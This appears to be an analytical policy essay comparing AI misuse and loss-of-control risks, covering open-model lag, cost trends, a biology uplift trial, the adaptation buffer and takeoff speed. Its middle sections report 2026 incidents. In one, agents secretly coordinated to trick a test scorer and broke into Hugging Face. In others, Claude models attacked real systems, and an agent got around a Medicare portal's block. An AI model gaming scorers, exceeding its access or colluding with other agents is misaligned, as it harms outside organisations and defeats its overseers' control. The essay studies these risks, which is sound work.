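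AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. The four-month figure is from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. The lag was just under seven months in a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, but AISI trusts this result less because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also have no active defenders. AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities, such as biology. The results also don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

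Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may make Chinese models look worse than they are, because the people who run them sometimes reach the models through outside providers whose versions perform worse. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests give models only simple tools, without the coding software that developers train them to use.

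The gap can also be larger than average on the hardest tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on hacking, could not complete the most difficult levels of a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable working assumption for most abilities, but the lag could be longer for the skills that matter most.

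### The falling price of an old capability

Capabilities also spread when they get cheaper. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both an open model and an older closed one could always complete. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. These figures use advertised prices. The saving might be smaller on a difficult attack, because tasks that a model always completes are relatively easy for it.

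Training gets cheaper too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips provide more computation for each dollar, and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences:

- **The access effect.** Reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it.
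- **The performance effect.** A given budget buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders can keep moving ahead.

Suppose a dangerous skill appears in a model that costs a billion dollars to train. At first only a few companies have it. A few years later a medium-sized firm can afford to train a model with the same skill, and eventually an individual can. By then the large companies have far more capable models, which they could use to defend everyone else. When a developer publishes a model's weights, people with small budgets can skip the training cost and pay only to run the model.

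Hurrying frontier development therefore makes a dangerous capability appear sooner, and encouraging open weights shortens the time before other actors have it too.

The performance effect fits Bessent's claim that the strongest model is the best defence. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always holds in biology, where an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a worse one. A lead is also less useful when models approach the best possible performance on a task and rivals catch up. Some dangerous tools may never have been limited to the largest companies. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

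### Whether AI makes attackers more successful

None of these figures gives p, because a model can do well on tests and still be little help to an attacker. Models now beat PhD-level experts by up to 60 percent on some open-ended chemistry and biology questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A laboratory experiment had a much less dramatic result.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 trying to learn the main steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody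 taught either group how to do the work, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

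Neither difference was statistically significant, but the participants with AI got further through the steps of almost every task and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. AI might have made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

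The obstacles were mostly practical. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that it had just a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It used models from mid-2025, and newer tools make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. It also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

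If AI multiplies each actor's yearly risk, p, by 1.4, the total yearly risk from ten actors who each start at 0.1 percent rises only from 1.0 to 1.4 percent. But AI could also raise N, the number of capable actors. More people in the AI group got started on tasks, and an attacker who would once have given up in the first week now has some chance of succeeding. Novices using mid-2025 models were still far from Bostrom's case, in which anybody with basic training could kill millions.

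Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, so test results probably carry over to real attacks more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, although no criminal was directing them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a security consultant's account that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions are evidence of criminal intent, but not of how many attacks succeed because of AI.

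There is better evidence that a small criminal group could now easily afford AI-written exploits. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. Each exploit cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet sent to users.

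### Making use of the adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should treat the months before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. She accepts that AI may soon help terrorists attack power grids or make pathogens, but she disputes that governments could keep such a capability out of everyone's hands indefinitely.

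Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a few large data centres. But a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox, needs fewer chips each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large garden, because soil contains traces of uranium. Export controls on chips can therefore delay a rival's frontier project but can't keep an old capability from terrorists for long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

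Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, and better tests can give earlier warning that a capability is coming. She wants governments to use the time to teach infrastructure companies to defend themselves, build the best models into security software, and plan how to recover from large attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise calls adaptation a crucial complement to changing what AI models can do.

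The software industry tried something like this in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The idea is that defenders get the capability first and attackers have to wait for an open model.

Mozilla's results are the clearest sign that early access helps. In a two-week collaboration, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 security flaws in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, equal to almost a fifth of the highly severe flaws it fixed in 2025. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Other developers seem to have been finding more flaws too, because Epoch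 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared.

These repairs can also help attackers. Once a developer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack people who have not installed the update. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, working alone, could build 8 exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone could download, later did the same kind of work. People who are slow to update may therefore be at greater risk for a short time after a month with 423 Firefox fixes, even though those fixes make the browser much safer for people who update quickly.

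Installing fixes limits defenders more than finding flaws does. The blogger jyn argued this after the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, warning that time was running out for Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful, saying that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. He is right about defences that a supplier can update for all its customers at once, but a hospital with old equipment and no security staff is closer to Papadatos's description.

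The length of the buffer is disputed. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and an unconfirmed comparison from September put Z.ai's newest open model level with it, which would make the buffer five months. Epoch AI's broader cyber index probably puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from shortly before Mythos, so by that measure defenders had somewhat longer. Five or six months was enough time for Mozilla to repair a great deal, but much too little to replace the software in a country's power stations.

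Access during the buffer was also narrow. The White House's limit on who could use Mythos reduced the risk of leaks but left more defenders without the model. An adoption-first government could reasonably focus on getting protective tools to hospitals and water companies before it promotes the newest open models to everyone.

Defences against biological threats take longer to build. Toner lists checks on orders for synthetic DNA, vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. A government could tighten DNA checks within months, but new vaccines can take years, far longer than a lag of four to eight months between closed and open models. For now, most of the protection comes from the practical difficulty that Hong and colleagues observed, and nobody knows how quickly better models or automated laboratories will reduce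 that difficulty.

Toner herself doubts that the strategy would work if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived at once. She also limits it to misuse, because people have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools but have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that gradual adaptation would protect against loss of control.

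## Misuse and loss of control compared

The agent incidents of 2026 only partly fit the idea that racing for the frontier risks loss of control and spreading AI risks misuse. The debate over national strategy often separates the two risks, as Toner does. The reasoning is that hurried developers build systems they can't manage, and that wider access lets more people use AI for violence. This is a reasonable first guess, since only a frontier developer could soon build an AI able to resist everyone else, and a terrorist is more likely to get a model that anyone can download.

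### How the two dangers differ

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but none has caused a catastrophe with it | Agents have escaped from tests, but nobody knows how likely a lasting escape is |
| Greatest severity | Billions of deaths from an engineered pathogen, or lasting tyranny | Human extinction, or a permanent loss of power to AI |
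| Warning signs | Smaller attacks, suspicious requests to hosted models, purchases of materials | Cheating and unauthorised actions in tests, unless the AI hides them |
| Reversibility | Survivors can usually recover and improve their defences | Perhaps none, if the AI can stop people from switching it off |
| Who can prevent it | Developers, police, software makers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Mainly the developer and whoever runs the AI |

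Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect about a tenth of humanity or more but allow recovery, from existential risks, from which humanity could not recover. Both misuse and loss of control could be existential, but most kinds of misuse would leave survivors who could learn from the disaster. Outsiders can also do more to prevent misuse than loss of control. A DNA supplier can refuse to sell to someone using an AI model it has never heard of, but few people outside OpenAI could have stopped its agents in July.

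Published estimates give some idea of likelihood. Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from misaligned AI and one in thirty from engineered pandemics. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave these median chances for the period up to 2100:

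| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| An engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 3% | 0.8% |
| An engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups considered AI the larger danger, but the specialists' estimate of the extinction risk from AI was eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for pathogens was a hundred times as high. The categories don't match misuse and loss of control exactly, since a catastrophe caused by AI could begin with a human attacker, and someone could engineer a pathogen without AI. The forecasts are also four years old and don't cover agents like those of 2026.

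On a question closer to loss of control, Rendall and colleagues report that 40 percent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. An AI that seeks power might fail to get it, so this isn't an estimate of catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The estimates justify taking both misuse and loss of control seriously, but they differ too much to establish which is more likely.

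### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis mostly concerns misuse, also distinguishes state risks from transition risks by how the danger builds up over time. A state risk continues for as long as some condition lasts, as with asteroids, which threaten humanity every year until people can deflect them. A transition risk is one that people pass through once, like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

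Misuse looks like a state risk. As long as defences are weak and AI can help people make pathogens, every year brings another chance of an attack. Loss of control looks more like a transition risk, concentrated in the period when AI first becomes more capable than the people overseeing it. If the first such systems are safe, they might help keep later ones safe.

A small yearly risk can add up to about as much as a large one-time risk. For example, at a hypothetical yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent.

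| Invented case | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.5% a year for 20 years | 9.5% |
| 0.5% a year for 50 years | 22% |
| 0.5% a year for 10 years, then 0.25% a year for 10 years | 7.2% |
| A single 10% gamble | 10% |

Few people would accept the single gamble if offered it, but a danger of 0.5 percent a year is easy to ignore. The remedies also differ, because better defences reduce a state risk in every later year, while preparation for a transition only helps if it is done beforehand.

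The case for delay depends partly on whether a safe superintelligence would end the danger of misuse. Suppose that waiting ten years to build superintelligence would halve the risk of losing control of it from 10 to 5 percent, and that misuse carries a risk of 0.5 percent a year in the meantime. If a safe superintelligence would end the danger of misuse, waiting lowers the total risk only from 10 to about 9.6 percent, because ten more years of misuse risk offset nearly all of the reduction. If misuse would remain just as dangerous afterwards, waiting doesn't add to the misuse risk, so it keeps its full benefit. Supporters of a frontier-first strategy who want to hurry therefore need to show that superintelligence would soon protect people from misuse.

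However, loss of control may not be a single transition. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that starts out aligned might not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. If every new model and every new group of agents brings another chance of failure, loss of control is also a state risk.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, without the full safeguards it applies when customers use its models. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises findings by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way and 700 joined the attack. The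 most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to the police and published a warning on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the alarm to the breach a day later. It restricted access to the weights of the main model involved and later paused some of its training.

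OpenAI could have acted much sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. The security team rebuilt the service and the tests resumed, but the people in charge did not know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

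*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs for similar cases after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left them connected, and they treated real computers as part of the exercise. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it saw the first signs and told the organisations four days later. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

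In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing a more ordinary task, researching public spending on medicines, when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked it from some of the information on 18 June. The agent got around the block and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' behaviour. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates). The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and a minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

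Australian officials may have been slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts reveal delays in Canberra, and the government's systems had not detected the intrusion. Richard Marles, the defence minister, called the impact relatively minor. But Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who saw "a significant escalation in seriousness" from earlier incidents. Marles was describing the damage, which was small. Chiodo's concern is easier to understand given that the agent overrode a government system's refusal while looking up statistics.

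Jose and Thomas add that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems. So the problem isn't limited to one company's training methods.

### Racing or carelessness

Nobody directed these attacks, so they were not misuse. They came from frontier companies, and OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Limiting which models the public can download would not have prevented any of the incidents described here in detail. These facts support the usual view that links frontier work with loss of control.

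It is harder to show that racing was to blame. Hurry could explain why OpenAI resumed its tests within days of a serious failure it did not understand. But OpenAI gives other causes. Its training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A company without rivals could make all these mistakes. The outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so this explanation rests mainly on the company's own account.

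Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is partly fair, since the models had false information about where they were. But in all four runs of the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it found evidence that its target was real, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases. The company has a commercial interest in blaming the test setup, though it also published the evidence against its models.

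Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, careful developers will have accidents too, and racing adds to the danger mostly by shortening the time between generations of agents. The incidents are strong evidence that frontier companies were careless, but only weak evidence that competition with China was the cause.

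### Misuse that starts at the frontier

A frontier developer creates some risk of misuse before it releases anything. Test models often run without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions, so a thief who copied one would get a model that could carry out attacks and had few safeguards. Probably only a well-resourced group could steal and run such a model, but several governments have the resources. Bengio and colleagues note that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

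The government that wins an AI race could also misuse the technology. Rendall and colleagues expect political leaders to want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. In that case, preventing loss of control would make misuse more dangerous, because an obedient AI is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one.

An escape could lead to misuse. Rendall and colleagues cite a speculative suggestion by Lukas Gloor that an AI trying to survive might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise them world domination. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in July, when OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset, where other people could have taken it.

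### Loss of control that starts with wide use

Frontier companies have more experience with AI agents than almost anyone else, and they still lost control of some of them. A hospital or a small bank will usually know less, but it may be using a safer product. After the July attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

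Even a very low failure rate matters when there are enough users. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. If 10,000 firms each gave agents 100 tasks a day, that rate would mean about 43 break-ins a day. A hundredfold improvement would reduce this to about three a week. The real number should be much lower, because Anthropic's runs were hacking exercises and most firms' tasks are not. But firms that run open-weight models themselves get the improvement only if they add similar protections, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

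In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is helping to investigate the Medicare breach, advised organisations to set explicit limits on what AI agents may plan and do by themselves, monitor them throughout each task, and have a way to halt them (ASD, 2026). Judging by the Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, most companies that use AI probably do not yet take all of these basic precautions.

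Agents can also make each other less safe. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent paused after noting in its reasoning that running code on the company's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In Anthropic's case, a security company that Claude had not targeted exposed its own passwords and keys when its automatic scanner installed Claude's malicious package.

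In July all the agents on the message board belonged to OpenAI, which could read their records and shut them down. If adoption succeeds, agents from thousands of firms will meet on shared services, and no single operator will be able to read all their records or shut them all down, so a failure could spread further before anyone understood it. Most such failures would still be accidents of the kind Jackson describes, because a moderately capable agent has little chance of resisting people who want to switch it off. Wide use is more likely to lead to a permanent loss of control if the models people adopt are close to the frontier.

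### Which danger deserves more weight

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon prioritizes misuse. He expects nuclear deterrence to hold, so he worries more about individuals and small groups who could make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or run mass campaigns that undermine social cohesion. Terrorists and hostile states already exist, so this view does not depend on assumptions about a future AI's goals. He also asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of it.

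Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They consider any analysis of an AI race that ignores loss of control drastically incomplete. The strongest reason to agree with them is severity. If a misuse catastrophe would kill 100 million people and loss of control would kill all eight billion, the invented figures used earlier give an average of about 10 million deaths from misuse over 20 years, and 800 million from the 10 percent chance of losing control. The two would be equal only if the chance of losing control fell to about 0.125 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI is higher than that, although it covers every way AI might cause extinction, not only loss of control.

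Someone who puts misuse first could reply that a pathogen might kill billions, which would close most of the gap between the two risks, or that multiplying eight billion deaths by a guessed probability produces only another guess. Both replies have some merit. The attackers are better documented for misuse, and governments already know how to build defences against it, so there is a good case for spending the next year's public money on it. On the available estimates, though, loss of control should probably count for more in deciding how fast to advance the frontier, because a mistake that leads to it may be impossible to correct.

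Brundage, in the same collection as Fearon, sees less need to choose between the two dangers. He argues that unrestrained competition makes accidents, misuse and war all more likely, and Grey and Segerie similarly treat race pressure as amplifying every kind of AI risk. Some precautions also address both dangers. Strong security around model weights protects against theft and makes it harder for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. Other precautions address only one, such as checks on DNA orders, which would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

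## How takeoff speed changes the balance of risks

Loss of control is more worrying if AI improves so fast that people have no time to correct a mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Bostrom's definitions of takeoff speed. AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days in a fast takeoff, within months or years in a moderate one, and over decades or longer in a slow one. Arguments about national strategy mostly concern the difference between a takeoff that lasts months and one that lasts decades.

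### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, think that people who disagree about AI strategy are often assuming different futures. Their Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), sorts those futures by three questions:

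- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will progress be "bounded and jagged", with a plateau and large differences between what AI does well and badly?
- Can rivals easily copy a breakthrough, for example by theft or distillation, or do they also need hardware, data and expertise that are hard to get?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or is it concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate American breakthroughs later?

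Three questions with two possible answers each give eight worlds. China races in Worlds One, Three, Five and Seven, so comparing these four shows what difference the answers to the other two questions make.

| World | Main danger | Diffusion | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: superintelligence, hard to copy | Loss of control, and escalation between the two powers | Less important than secrecy and strict export controls | A mutual limit is plausible but fragile |
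| Three: superintelligence, easy to copy | Terrorists and rogue states getting the technology | Hard to prevent, so countries need resilience | Hard to enforce, but the shared danger might make a deal more viable |
| Five: bounded, hard to copy | Biological, cyber and military misuse | Rapid adoption at home and abroad, with models kept secure | Not proposed |
| Seven: bounded, easy to copy | Chinese systems that spy on users or spread influence operations | The core of foreign policy | Not proposed |

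World One is closest to the future Aschenbrenner expects. Sullivan and Feldman think it might justify a new Manhattan Project. They also think that if the American government reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop others from doing so. In World Seven, they suggest publishing or widely licensing "safe versions" of important American systems, though published versions might not stay safe.

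If China isn't racing, restraint becomes easier. In World Two, where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the United States could slow down on its own to give safety work time to catch up.

The framework is more about where AI progress ends than how fast it gets there, so speed has to be considered separately. Superintelligence that arrived after thirty years of steady progress would belong in World One, but governments would have had decades to prepare for it. Bounded AI could reach its plateau within two years, leaving them hardly any time.

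### What a four-month lag is worth

If AI capability doubles every D months, the leader's models are 2^(L/D) times as capable as those of a developer L months behind. In the table, capability is the length of task a model can complete, and L is four months, roughly the recent gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

| Doubling time (D) | Size of a four-month lag | When the leader's model can do 16-hour tasks, the follower's can do | Frontier progress during a two-month safety test |
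|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Half a doubling (1.4 times) | 11-hour tasks | A quarter of a doubling |
| 4 months | One doubling (2 times) | 8-hour tasks | Half a doubling |
| 1 month | Four doublings (16 times) | 1-hour tasks | Two doublings |

The same lead is a much larger advantage in the bottom row, which strengthens the frontier-first case. But testing also puts a company further behind. If capability doubles every month, a company that tests for two months releases a model only a quarter as capable as the newest one, so the pressure to skip tests is much greater.

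The leader's bigger advantage doesn't help defenders. They still have four months before followers reach today's level, and new dangers arrive more often. If every doubling brings one new dangerous capability, defenders in the top row are preparing for a new capability about half the time, while those in the bottom row are always preparing for four at once. Toner doubted that adaptation would work in that situation.

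*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes other possible changes. (This is Alan Chan of the research group GovAI, not the China specialist Kyle Chan.) A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which would give its rivals more reason to attack first. As AI took over AI research, people would have fewer chances to notice faults and might lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could also sabotage the development of its successors.

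The lag might not stay at four months. If followers stay half a doubling behind, perhaps because they can copy quickly, a four-month lag at D = 8 shrinks to two weeks at D = 1. If only the leader has AI good enough to speed up its research, the lag could grow. Segal expects that rapidly self-improving systems would leave middle powers such as India and Japan permanently behind. Fast progress can therefore produce a decisive lead or almost eliminate the adaptation buffer, depending on how easily followers can copy the leader.

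The calculation is limited because a model that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make its owner twice as powerful. For example, an army still has to build the drones that a better model designs.

### What changes if progress is slow

If the doubling time is eight months or more, a developer loses little by testing for another two months, and Ding's description of the contest as a marathon becomes more plausible. People are also more likely to notice an AI system behaving badly before it is capable enough to resist them.

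In a slower takeoff, people would spend longer living with AI that can help attackers and cause accidents. In Gan's takeoff model, a pause removes the danger of training new models, but models already in use still pose a risk for as long as they remain in use (what Bostrom calls a "state risk"). That risk shrinks only as safety research advances.

Suppose people use AI at a fixed level for ten years, and it starts with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If nobody learns anything about safety, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 70 percent. At the rate of learning Gan assumes, each year of research removes nearly two thirds of the remaining danger, and the ten-year chance falls to about 11 percent. Gan's model concerns misaligned AI, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse if defences improve steadily. In his model, slowing down without any learning only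 prolongs the exposure.

A slow takeoff is safer mainly if institutions use the time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up when AI does, and that rapid progress could push governments into restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use to solve other problems.

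A slower takeoff would help most in biology, provided that governments paid for biological defences. Alan Chan and colleagues think cyberdefence might keep up with cyberattacks even during very fast progress, since AI can speed up both. AI could do less to speed up vaccine manufacture and distribution.

### Cases that fit neither pattern

World Three combines fast progress with easy copying, and neither national strategy offers much protection there. A frontier-first government would have a lead of perhaps two weeks, too short for serious testing. An adoption-first government would be promoting models faster than hospitals and power companies could prepare for them. Sullivan and Feldman recommend racing "defensively", which means staying at the frontier and adding new security with every advance, but that would be extremely hard at this speed. The case for joint restraint is strongest in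 this world. Progress may also slow on its own, because Sullivan and Feldman expect many AI companies to fail once rivals can copy everything they make, and investors might then stop funding rapid progress.

Severe misuse is also possible when progress is slow. Jagged AI might become very good at one dangerous task without ever reaching superintelligence. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and did much better than human virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures. If AI plateaued just above this level, loss of control would become less likely, but followers would all catch up with the leader, and misuse would remain a danger until defences improved. The rapid adoption that Sullivan and Feldman recommend for World Five would be risky if the adopted models had this kind of skill.

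Progress could also be fast inside laboratories and slow everywhere else. Ding might be right that a technology takes decades to change an economy, even if a company's unreleased models improved tenfold in a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until the company deployed the models. A government that judged AI by its effects on employment and output would react much too late.

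### How fast AI is improving now

Most estimates of the doubling time use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to Alan Chan and colleagues, this horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. IFP still uses a doubling time of seven months, while AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates four to four and a half. Across this range, a four-month lag equals 0.6 to 1.3 doublings, which is useful to the leader but probably not decisive.

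The lag could become more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they measure AI's share of the work, not how fast models improve. Productivity estimates vary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic report that put the figure at about 4 times.

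The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, doubling every two months instead of every four, a four-month lag would equal two doublings rather than one.

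METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for predicting what happens next.

Public measurements show less acceleration. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's tests put the Mythos models on a steeper trend. METR could examine unreleased models, which may explain some of the difference. According to thezvi, someone looking only at public models could reasonably conclude that there was a single jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

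Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that public tests make AI look too capable because they use tidy tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday work than METR's charts suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on those charts implied.

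Naam and METR could both be right. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published the same detail, while METR's estimate is only about Anthropic. They also measure different things. A laboratory's models can improve faster on a broad index while its staff still give them only short tasks. The evidence makes it likely that AI has sped up research in at least one leading company, but it does not show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

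### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

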